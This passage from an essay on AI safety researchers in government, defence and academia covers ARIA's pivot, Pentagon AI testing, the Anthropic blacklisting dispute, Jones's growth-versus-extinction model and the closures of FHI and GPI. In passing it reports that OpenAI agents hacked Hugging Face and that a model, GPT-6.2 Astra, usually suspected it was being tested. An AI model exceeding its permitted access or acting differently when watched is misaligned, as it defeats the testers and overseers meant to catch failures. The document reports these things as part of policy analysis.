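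In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme when he realised he would probably reject every applicant, because frontier models were acquiring the same abilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition at once, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools. It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

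Dalrymple redirected 30% of the programme's budget after a couple of conversations because AI progress had surprised him. Very few safety researchers in government could do that. There is no sign that officials wanted a tamer programme, but its main safety goal still shrank. A programme director can pay for a gatekeeper but cannot make an AI company use it, and Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, starting with provably secure software.

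Some safety researchers might object to the new plan as well. Dalrymple hopes frontier companies will train their next models with ARIA's open-source tools, partly because a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary tests. This training would also make the models better at formal reasoning, and researchers who think AI is already advancing too fast may not want British taxpayers to help.

### Testing at the Pentagon

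An adviser on testing has less money to spend but works closer to the systems that soldiers will use. The Pentagon created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, for military use. According to Khlaaf and West, the task force assessed the models' general abilities and did not build on the military's existing safety standards. When it ended, a new unit, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, was created for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

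Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. A model can do well on general tests and still perform badly at a specific military task. Israeli forces, for example, used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, although such models have performed poorly in Arabic. A good tester would have counted the models' errors on similar recordings, with background noise and local dialect, before anyone used the output to choose a target.

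Khlaaf and West are critics of the whole effort, and the Pentagon had published few details of the new unit's methods, so better, classified tests may exist. The ending should still worry anyone considering becoming an adviser, because a task force can recommend tests, but its superiors decide whether to run them or start the rollout.

AI companies supply advisers too. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) promises security-cleared engineers to help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". This could mean that the researchers approve each new use, or only that they are kept informed. Because they work for the company whose product they are judging, the Pentagon still needs its own testers.

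### An outside institute in Washington

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, decided to work with defence agencies from outside. *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced the Frontier Security Institute on 2 June, calling it a "translation layer" between AI developers and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. The institute will first work on the security of advanced models, how military operators test and use them, and AI's effect on stability between countries.

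CAIS staffed the institute with people who already knew Washington, rather than taking the usual approach of sending alignment researchers into agencies such as the Pentagon. Isaac Harris, the director, spent 23 years in the US Navy, commanded a destroyer and advised the defence secretary on China and technology security. Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, has been acting commerce secretary. Aaron Frank, a social scientist who runs the research, came from RAND. Officials will probably return their calls, but none of the three is an alignment researcher, so the institute will have to get much of its safety knowledge from CAIS or from the AI companies.

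Staff at an outside body can choose their subjects and criticise a policy without risking a government job, but they have no authority and depend on invitations. The Frontier Security Institute's *For AI Researchers*, a preview page of its website, offers "closed-door" meetings between companies and government, and outsiders will find it hard to judge what those meetings achieve. Another preview page, *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, proposes to combine findings that companies cannot legally share with each other, which would be useful if the companies agreed.

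In the announcement, Harris worries mainly that national-security bodies could fall behind the AI companies. That is as much a reason for them to adopt AI faster as to adopt it carefully. The institute is six months old, too young to judge by its results.

### Secrecy, enemies and haste

Biddle had to sue to get more than 400 pages about the July 2025 contracts, and many of the documents were heavily redacted. An embedded researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a classified system can tell her superiors, an inspector general or Congress, but she can't publish it, so other safety researchers can't check her result or learn from it. Civilian testers can have the same problem, as CAISI's did when their public reports stopped, but it is normal in defence work. Khlaaf and West add that few people ever see both how a model is built, which companies keep secret, and how armies use it, which is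 classified.

Defence agencies also think about enemies first, as their job requires. This suits research on hacking or stolen models, but it can lead them to neglect accidents. A targeting system may mistake a bus for a troop carrier because of a flaw that nobody planted. Khlaaf and West argue that officials should not rank security above safety, because the two are closely connected. For example, an enemy who learned about the targeting flaw could trigger it on purpose.

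The third drawback is pressure to deploy systems. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda the Pentagon issued on 9 January 2026. In one of them, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Defense Secretary Hegseth told commanders that "speed wins" and that they should measure adoption rates. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senior leaders receive monthly progress reports on the new AI projects, according to Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*. If a tester asks for three more months, her manager will know that the delay will make those reports look worse.

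Hegseth has a point when delay would leave troops without a defence they need. His rule makes much less sense for a system that picks targets, because a mistake can kill people who were no threat.

According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, believes the department has used too little AI. In September 2026 he publicly rejected an Anthropic researcher's warning about AI risk (Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*, 2026). He would probably be unwilling to host someone who wanted to study loss of control, but he might host someone who promised to make models more reliable.

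### Did AI safety help to lower military standards?

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, accuse the AI safety field of making this haste easier to justify. Their argument starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later worked on nuclear power. Starr separated the engineers' job of estimating how likely a technology is to hurt people from society's job of deciding, through its representatives and regulators, how much harm to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life.

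Engineers turn such limits into requirements for equipment. On one common four-level scale, a safety device is allowed to fail up to 1,000 times in 10,000 uses at the lowest level and at most once at the highest.

Nobody has agreed on a limit of this kind for AI. Khlaaf and West claim that AI companies and safety organisations have used their own judgement instead, citing a race with China and speculative existential risks to justify looser standards. They also say that these groups adopted engineers' vocabulary and changed its meaning, which Khlaaf and West call "safety revisionism".

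Khlaaf and West's main example is the safety case, which traditionally measures one system, in one setting, against an existing limit. They complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses the safety case to set that limit. Other proposed safety cases claim that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability. An officer who has to approve a system might recognise the term "safety case" and assume that the system had met the usual standard. Khlaaf and West criticise AISI for a similar approach and cite Geoffrey Irving's work on safety cases there.

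They make a good case that the words have changed meaning, but they have much less evidence that the change lowered a military standard. Task Force Lima is their strongest example, yet they do not identify an official who accepted a weaker test because of something a safety researcher wrote. The Israeli examples show an army using poorly tested AI, which it might well have done if nobody had ever written about alignment. Hegseth openly named alignment as something to trade for speed, so he didn't need the safety field's vocabulary as cover.

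Events have also weakened part of the argument. In 2025 Khlaaf and West treated the danger of models acting on their own against people's wishes as speculative. The following summer OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Traditional standards would be hard to apply to such systems, because engineers estimate failure rates from tests and assume that the equipment will behave the same way in use, as a brake does. GPT-6.2 Astra usually suspected that AISI was testing it, so its failure rate in tests may be a poor guide to what it would do in the field.

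This strengthens the usual reply to Khlaaf and West, which is that armies will build AI anyway and need people who understand how it fails. OpenAI defends its agreement with a related argument, that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models". Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, says that national-security bodies need partners "fluent in both worlds". They are probably right that armies will build AI whatever safety researchers do.

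A researcher who joins a defence or security agency does not necessarily make its systems safer. She probably does if she can keep a weapon out of service until it passes a demanding test. If she can only contribute a few pages to the approval documents, she may make a weak test look respectable, as Khlaaf and West fear.

The remedy Khlaaf and West propose would help an embedded safety researcher. They want the military to keep its existing standards and test each AI system for its particular use, while public bodies decide how much risk is acceptable. They admit that agreeing on such limits can take years or decades. In the meantime, the researcher could add tests for deception to the existing reliability tests. Neither safety researchers nor the people who run the existing tests are well placed to do this alone.

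### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). The company prohibited two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) describes court-released emails in which Michael argued about this with Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. The talks failed, and in early 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

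Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was lawful. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority, quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining military operations. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant one, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

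Without waiting for the outcome, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models by September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement, but the reports they cite about the difficulty of removing Claude date from March.

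Suppose a safety-minded official had been in charge of testing AI at the Pentagon throughout the dispute.

| Question | Who decided or argued it | What she could have added |
|---|---|---|
| May a supplier forbid a lawful use? | Hegseth and Michael, then judges | Very little |
| Is AI reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons? | Anthropic said no; the Pentagon wanted no company veto | Error rates from realistic trials |
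| Could Anthropic's restrictions make an operation fail? | The appeals judges took the risk seriously | A count of how often Claude refused or stopped during exercises |
| How fast should the Pentagon replace Claude? | Pentagon leaders | A list of systems whose new model had not passed its tests |

A testing official would have had least to offer on surveillance. Law and politics determine how much of Americans' data the government may search, and a more reliable model only makes the searches more effective. OpenAI's agreement rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but it ties the limit to existing legal authorities, so much depends on how government lawyers read them. She could insist on logs that let an inspector see what the system had searched for, but she could not decide which searches are lawful.

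She had more room to argue for limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic had objected partly on the grounds that AI was not yet reliable enough, which the Pentagon could test. Michael's public complaint, as Toh and Mullins quote it, was about letting a company set the military's rules. An official who proposed the same restriction as Pentagon policy, with trial results to support it, would have avoided that complaint. Michael might still have refused, given how much he and Hegseth wanted speed.

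She would also have made her case in private, and if she had lost, probably nobody outside would have known. Anthropic has lost most of the Pentagon's classified work, but because it refused openly and then sued, the public can read the emails and two courts have had to explain their decisions.

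## Can economics and other academic fields take up safety questions?

An academic economist who thought Hegseth was wrong about AI could publish her reasons under her own name and keep her job, though she would have no power over weapons or AI models. But economists staff finance ministries, central banks and competition authorities, so an argument that becomes respectable in economics departments can reach officials whom safety researchers might never meet.

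### What economists can add

In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of academic economists, held a conference at Stanford on transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all mental work. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise its 16 papers in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. Several of the papers take a worry familiar to safety researchers and propose a mechanism for it that economists can debate.

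Pascual Restrepo concludes in a paper that wages may converge on the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a computer could do an accountant's yearly work for $3,000 (an invented figure), employers would have no reason to pay the accountant more. Wages would shrink towards zero as a share of national income, even if some people still had jobs.

Nearly all income would then go to whoever owned the computers, land and companies. One response is "universal basic capital", which would give everyone an ownership stake. The idea appears in a Stanford essay collection described in Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*. Governments would also lose the income taxes they depend on. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood work out how a state could move from taxing wages to taxing consumption, and later to taxing AI systems directly.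 Their work is relevant to 80,000 Hours' fear that governments will neglect citizens whose work no longer funds the state.

Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton find that in countries that import AI, workers could lose jobs while monopoly suppliers raise the prices everyone pays. Benjamin Jones argues that physical experiments, regulators and slow adopters would slow growth even if machine intelligence were unlimited, which is close to what Kapoor and colleagues say about bottlenecks.

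Economists also have experience correcting bad incentives. A company that releases a dangerous model keeps the profit if things go well and bears only a small part of the harm if they go badly, much like a factory that pollutes a river. The usual remedies are taxes, liability and compulsory insurance. Safety researchers can say which precautions would work, but most have never had to design a rule that gives companies a reason to take them.

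### Why economists expected less from AI

For a long time, most economists set aside the possibility that AI could replace most human work. As Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* recalls, their favourite example was that cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers. In standard models, too, the tasks left to people often become more valuable when machines take over others, but this holds only if people still have some valuable tasks to do.

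Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used a survey to test how far opinion has moved in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title.

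On average, the economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even "moderate" progress meant AI that could do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. Yet the median member of every group, AI specialists included, expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with the usual medium-term forecast of 2% from governments and private forecasters.

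Karger and colleagues then asked everyone to suppose that progress would be rapid, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and compressing years of research into months or days. Under that assumption, the economists forecast growth of 3.5% by 2050, and the experts as a whole about 4%. The economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%. The experts attributed about half of that decline, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. These are large changes, but the American economy grew about as fast after the Second World War.

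Many safety researchers would find the economists' 3.5% forecast baffling in a world where a machine can outdo any paralegal or programmer. The economists attributed their cautious forecasts overall to slow adoption, shortages of infrastructure, an ageing population, government responses and the history of earlier technologies. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would improve. A safety researcher who demonstrates the latest model at an economics seminar will therefore change few forecasts. Using economists' own methods to show which bottlenecks AI could remove, and how soon, would work better.

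The sample over-represents economists who already publish or speak about AI, so the rest of the profession may be more sceptical. The sample is also small, and the models AISI tested later in 2026 were much stronger than those available when the survey closed.

### How Korinek and others built a bridge

Korinek came to AI from economics. His early research was on financial crises, and he turned entirely to AI over the last decade, according to a Richmond Fed interview. He joined the University of Virginia in 2018 and has since testified to the US Senate on preparing workers for AI. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) also lists his affiliation with GovAI, a research centre that grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He was one of a handful of experts who wrote a report on AI for the G7, according to UVA Today's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform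 Our Economy?* (2025).

Economists organised around the subject quickly. A workshop at Asilomar in March 2024 led to the *ETAI White Paper* (2024), on what economists should study. In August 2025 Korinek launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at Virginia, and a month later he organised the NBER conference with Ajay Agrawal of Toronto and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford. The three also published a research agenda that year with nine "grand challenges", which include AI safety and the concentration of decision-making power.

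At the conference, Brynjolfsson asked the speakers to "suspend disbelief" and assume that AI as capable as a country full of geniuses already existed. This was a clever way to recruit cautious economists, who could use ordinary theory to work out the consequences of such AI without risking looking foolish to colleagues by predicting it. The University of Chicago Press published the results as *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026) and mentions possible existential risks to humanity in its description of the book, which few economics publishers would have done ten years earlier.

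None of this is embedding in the strict sense, because Korinek was an economist before he worked on AI. Philip Trammell comes closer. He was an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for research on how to do the most good, and helped with the research for the 2024 white paper. By March 2026 he was at Stanford and Basil Halperin, who had helped with the same paper, was at Virginia. Both are co-authors of the survey by Karger and colleagues. (AI companies have a presence here too: Korinek sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, and Microsoft helps to fund the NBER's work on AI.)

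### Jones's model, step by step

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist known for models of growth, told SIEPR, the university's institute for economic policy, that AI could be more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had made some rough calculations out of curiosity, and the answers surprised him. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) turns these calculations into a problem other economists would recognise by asking how long a society should run a technology that makes everyone richer but might kill them all.

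The model has three main ingredients:

- The **growth rate**, g, is how fast consumption per person rises each year while the AI runs. Jones uses 10%, about five times the American average over the past 150 years.
- The **yearly extinction risk**, δ, is the chance that a year of running the AI ends humanity. Jones tries 1% and 2%, and describes both figures as "completely made up".
- The **curvature of utility**, γ, is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists also call it risk aversion. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people are. When γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling that even infinite wealth cannot lift.

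If society runs the AI for T years, consumption grows from its present level, c₀, to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c for ever. He gives death a utility of zero. Society should then choose T to make this as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is the utility of consuming c. Population and time discounting only multiply the whole expression by a constant, so they do not affect the choice.

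Running the AI a little longer has an expected cost of δ × u(c), the added risk of extinction times everything the survivors would lose. The benefit is g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption times the value of one more unit of it. Society should stop when the cost catches up with the benefit, at δu(c) = gcu′(c). Dividing both sides by δcu′(c) gives Jones's stopping rule:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

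The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The usual estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and a person there consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6 today. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the right side is 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

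How rich that is depends on the curvature, γ. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, the left side equals 6 + ln c when γ is 1, and reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. When γ is 2, it equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen 57%, to 11/7 of today's level.

| Curvature (γ) | Yearly risk (δ) | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
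|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 1 or 2 | 2% | 0 | Today's | 0% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the right side falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on.

Awkwardly for economists who expect little growth from AI, the rule implies that they should want to stop sooner than enthusiasts who accept the same estimate of the danger. At a growth rate of 3.5%, their forecast for rapid progress, society should refuse any yearly risk above about 0.6% (3.5 divided by 6). If the economy would have grown by 2% anyway, AI adds only 1.5 points and the limit falls to 0.25%.

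Jones also considers a single gamble in which humanity either dies at once or enjoys the benefits permanently. With γ at 2, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9% for 10% growth and 7.1% for immediate infinite consumption. If the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because longer lives do not lose their value as extra money does. When Jones gives future people nearly as much weight as present ones, a society that expects both infinite consumption and the lower death rate should accept a risk above 90%. Many safety researchers who care about future generations would have expected that weighting to lower the acceptable risk.

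### What gets lost in translation

Jones keeps the safety field's central claim, that a technology's benefits might not justify a small chance of extinction, but puts it in units that officials already use. Regulators, for example, compare the cost of a safer road with the value of the lives it would save. Economists who have never read about alignment can check the algebra, dispute the value of γ and see how much the answer changes.

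However, almost everything that safety researchers study affects the result only through δ, a number that Jones invented. This includes whether an AI system hides its abilities and whether its monitors would notice. Jones's model has just two outcomes, survival and extinction, so it would count gradual disempowerment as survival. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although Jones acknowledges that many people disagree.

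Jones also admits that he left out safety research, which might reduce the risk if society waited. A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added the option of a pause. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code, and in the corrected version pausing was sometimes best. Jones filled part of the gap himself in his paper for the NBER conference, where he estimates that a country should probably spend more than 1% of national income a year on reducing existential risk from AI, and about 16% in his baseline case.

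The simplification that a single planner decides for everyone is harder to fix. Several companies and at least two governments are actually deciding, and a company that stopped after 4.5 years would save nobody if its rivals continued. Economists have good tools for studying such races, so a safety researcher in an economics department could usefully start with this problem.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

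The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding, and it lasted 19 years. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how Bostrom tried to protect his researchers from ordinary academic demands. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was highly productive. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk to a wide audience, and the institute lists early work on AI governance, on agents that people can safely interrupt, and on AI that does not lie. Jan Leike, who later helped create the main method for training chatbots on human feedback, spent time there, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the EU's Scientific Panel worked there. Jan Brauner of the AI Office published research on COVID policy with FHI.

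FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI eventually outgrew the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers.

Ough heard very different explanations of what went wrong. FHI's staff complained of pointless bureaucracy. Getting one small grant into their account took 308 emails. During the pandemic, a donor offered to pay for a larger COVID forecasting project, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, wrote of "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" in a final report quoted by The Oxford Times.

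Other insiders also blamed FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's programme for young researchers, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

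The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, with occasional exceptions. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and he apologised. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email played no part in the decision. Publicly, the university said only that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research.

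The faculty at Oxford constrained FHI by controlling its posts and money, though nobody there seems to have stopped it from publishing an unwelcome idea. An academic can be completely free to write and still be unable to hire a colleague or accept a grant, and research on advanced AI often needs both.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018, which studied many of the same questions, so dislike of the subject probably does not fully explain FHI's closure. Ough describes GPI as less zany than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. Its researchers published in leading philosophy and economics journals. It held 20 workshops, and its training programme for future economics doctoral students placed 14 alumni at universities including Stanford, MIT and Chicago.

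The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also closed, at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI. The history on its website gives no reason, so we cannot conclude that Oxford rejected this kind of research regardless of how its practitioners behaved. But adopting academic habits evidently did not guarantee GPI's survival. Its alumni were more secure, because economists with posts at other universities do not lose them when an Oxford institute closes.

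### Which questions can an academic afford?

Journals are slow to publish. Jones presented his model in a lecture in May 2023 (Markus' Academy, *Chad Jones*, 2023). The NBER circulated it that November, and the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), appeared in December 2024, 19 months after the lecture. Trammell and Korinek circulated a survey of growth under transformative AI in 2020, and GPI still listed it as forthcoming when the institute closed in 2025.

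Economists share working papers early, so readers need not wait for journal publication. Karger and colleagues released theirs within about a month of closing their survey. The delay mostly hurts junior authors. An American assistant professor typically has six or seven years to earn tenure, a permanent post, and the colleagues who decide look mainly at published articles. Few assistant professors can spend five years on a paper about a technology their department considers speculative. Jones and Korinek both had established reputations in conventional subjects before they took up AI.

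Slow publication also favours theory. AISI measured a five-month doubling time for hacking tasks, so a test of current models would be almost four doublings out of date after 19 months, while Jones's algebra will not age in that way. An academic who needs journal articles therefore has a reason to leave bodies like AISI to make the measurements that a safety institute or regulator would find most useful.

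A discipline's standards can improve the safety field's ideas as well as narrow them. In 2024 Elliott Thornley of GPI published a paper in *Philosophical Studies* that presented the shutdown problem, the difficulty of designing a capable AI agent that will let people turn it off, as a puzzle for decision theorists. His colleague David Thorstad argued in philosophy journals against some of the field's founding assumptions, including the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself and the calculations that assign enormous value to preventing extinction. A safety nonprofit might not have funded those papers, and the field needs critics who know its arguments well.

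The NBER also forbids policy recommendations in its publications. Jones can calculate in an NBER volume that a country should spend 16% of its income on AI safety, but he has to publish any appeal to Congress elsewhere. This matters little to a tenured professor, who can write a newspaper article the same week. A doctoral student who wants to work on AI risk has less freedom. She would be wise to write most of her thesis on a question her examiners already recognise, such as market power or the taxation of capital, and use advanced AI as the test case.

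## How much difference can one embedded researcher make?

The difference a safety researcher makes inside a ministry depends on what the ministry would have done without her, which nobody can observe. She doesn't even have a record like the citations that an economist who writes about AI can check.

An embedded researcher's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with her in the job and what would have happened with whoever would otherwise have held it. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients, so she can't take credit for all 100. The organisation used this argument a lot in its early years, and the article apologises for sometimes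 overstating it. An employer may not be able to find anyone else at the same salary, or the best candidate may be far better than the runner-up. When the best candidate takes the job, the runner-up also goes on to do something else, which may be just as useful.

The difference one researcher makes varies from post to post. The EU AI Office went a long time without a lead scientific adviser, so the post might have stayed vacant without the person it eventually appointed. A Horizon fellow is easier to replace, because Horizon can offer the place to the next applicant on its list, who may well worry about the same risks.

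### An estimate with invented numbers

A rough estimate of the effect multiplies four terms and subtracts a fifth:

years in post × chance that the agency uses her advice × improvement over the next-best appointee × stakes − what she would have achieved elsewhere

Suppose the agency makes one important decision about AI each year. The stakes are the gap between the best and worst realistic results of that decision. The improvement is the share of that gap that the researcher closes and the next-best appointee would have left open. The unit of value is one year of her ordinary work outside government.

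Collin Burns's few days at the American testing centre seem to fit the first of these two cases, but the figures are all illustrative and not drawn from his time there.

| | Director who lasts four days | Adviser who stays two years |
|---|---|---|
| Years in post | 0.011 | 2 |
| Chance per year that the agency uses the advice | 40% | 10% |
| Improvement over the next-best appointee | 20% | 20% |
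| Stakes of one year's decision | 200 | 100 |
| Achieved in the post | 0.2 | 4 |
| Given up elsewhere | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Net effect | −0.3 | +1.5 |

The amount given up includes half a year that each of them loses to applying, settling in and finding the next job.

The director's influence is worth 16 units a year and the adviser's only 2 over two years, so a director who kept the job would overtake the adviser in about seven weeks. That estimate is too generous because it assumes a new director has influence from the first day. If the first three months count for nothing, it would take nearly five months.

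With these figures, the directorship is still the better choice unless the researcher expects at least a 94% chance of losing it in the first week. She doesn't know how long the post will last when she accepts it, and if she stayed two years, her net effect would be 29.5.

The first four terms multiply, so halving any of them halves what the adviser achieves in the post. Some are more uncertain than others. The next table varies one term at a time, over a range a reasonable person might defend, and shows the adviser's net effect.

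| Term | Low value | Net effect | High value | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in post | 1 | +0.5 | 4 | +3.5 |
| Chance that the agency uses the advice | 2% | −1.7 | 30% | +9.5 |
| Improvement over the next-best appointee | 0% | −2.5 | 50% | +7.5 |
| Stakes | 10 | −2.1 | 1,000 | +37.5 |
| Yearly achievement elsewhere | 0.5 | +2.8 | 3 | −3.5 |

The adviser's result depends most on the stakes, which are also the easiest term to inflate. Anyone who raises the stakes because AI might kill everyone should also raise the value of technical safety work, which cancels much of the gain. If the adviser is no better than the runner-up, she has given up her other work for nothing, however high the stakes are. The director's result depends most on time in post.

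### How much depends on one official?

80,000 Hours' *Policy and political skills* crudely estimates the stakes by dividing the American government's discretionary budget, about $1.7 trillion a year, by the number of people at each level. This gives $700,000 for each federal employee, $4.6 million for each one in Washington and $425 million for each political appointee. 80,000 Hours concedes that these averages are probably too high. Money is also a poor measure of AI safety work. The American testing centre has a tiny budget, but one of its findings could help the Commerce Department decide whether to restrict a model.

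The guide's best example is Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who joined the US Food and Drug Administration in 1960. A month later she received her first drug to review, thalidomide. The manufacturer pressed her to approve it, but she insisted on more rigorous tests. The drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, only 17 of them in the United States.

Kelsey worked for a regulator, so the manufacturer had to deal with her objections. If a tester at AISI found an equally serious fault in a model, the company could still release the model. Her case is also famous because such cases are rare. 80,000 Hours says that many civil servants it talks to don't feel they have much influence, and that it has not checked the success stories it heard from others.

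### Will anyone use the advice?

Some of the best evidence that politicians act on research comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomly chose about half of 1,818 mayors going to a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter summarised trials showing that the letters work. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. At that attendance rate, it took about 26 invitations to get one more municipality to send the letters.

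Ten points is probably too optimistic for a briefing on AI. Reminder letters are cheap and simple, but a rule that delays a frontier model could cost its developer a lot, and the developer's lobbyists will be talking to the same minister. Some politicians are also hard to persuade on any subject. In a separate experiment with 764 local officials, Hjort and colleagues found that about a quarter did not change their estimate of a policy's effect after learning a study's result.

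The Brazilian result also complicates the case for embedding, because the presenter changed policy in 45 minutes without staying on. An embedded researcher has to achieve more than a good briefing from an outsider, which costs very little. She is most likely to do so when officials can't predict what they will need to ask. For example, Geoffrey Irving's colleagues at AISI wanted his help with the Seoul commitments within days of his arrival.

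DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied whether governments adopt ideas they have tested themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services. The trials tested letters, emails and similar messages, for example to get more people to pay overdue fines. City staff had helped design the messages and had dealt with any political objections beforehand, but the cities later adopted only 27% of the messages.

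The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. They adopted 30% of the messages that had clearly worked and 25% of those whose results had pointed the wrong way. It mattered much more whether the city had already been sending a similar letter before the trial. Cities kept the change in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but in only 6 of the 52 where the trial had introduced a completely new letter. That is a gap of 55 percentage points, while researchers and behavioural specialists had expected 11. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia. Staff can easily edit a letter they already send, but someone has to take charge of sending a new one.

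A safety researcher should therefore look for things her agency already does and add to them. She might add a question about loss of control to a procurement form, or a test for deception to an existing set of tests. Someone on the staff is more likely than a visitor to know which forms and tests exist. But many of the safety field's larger proposals, such as a procedure for ordering a company to shut down a model, would be new almost everywhere and probably have worse odds than the 52 new letters did.

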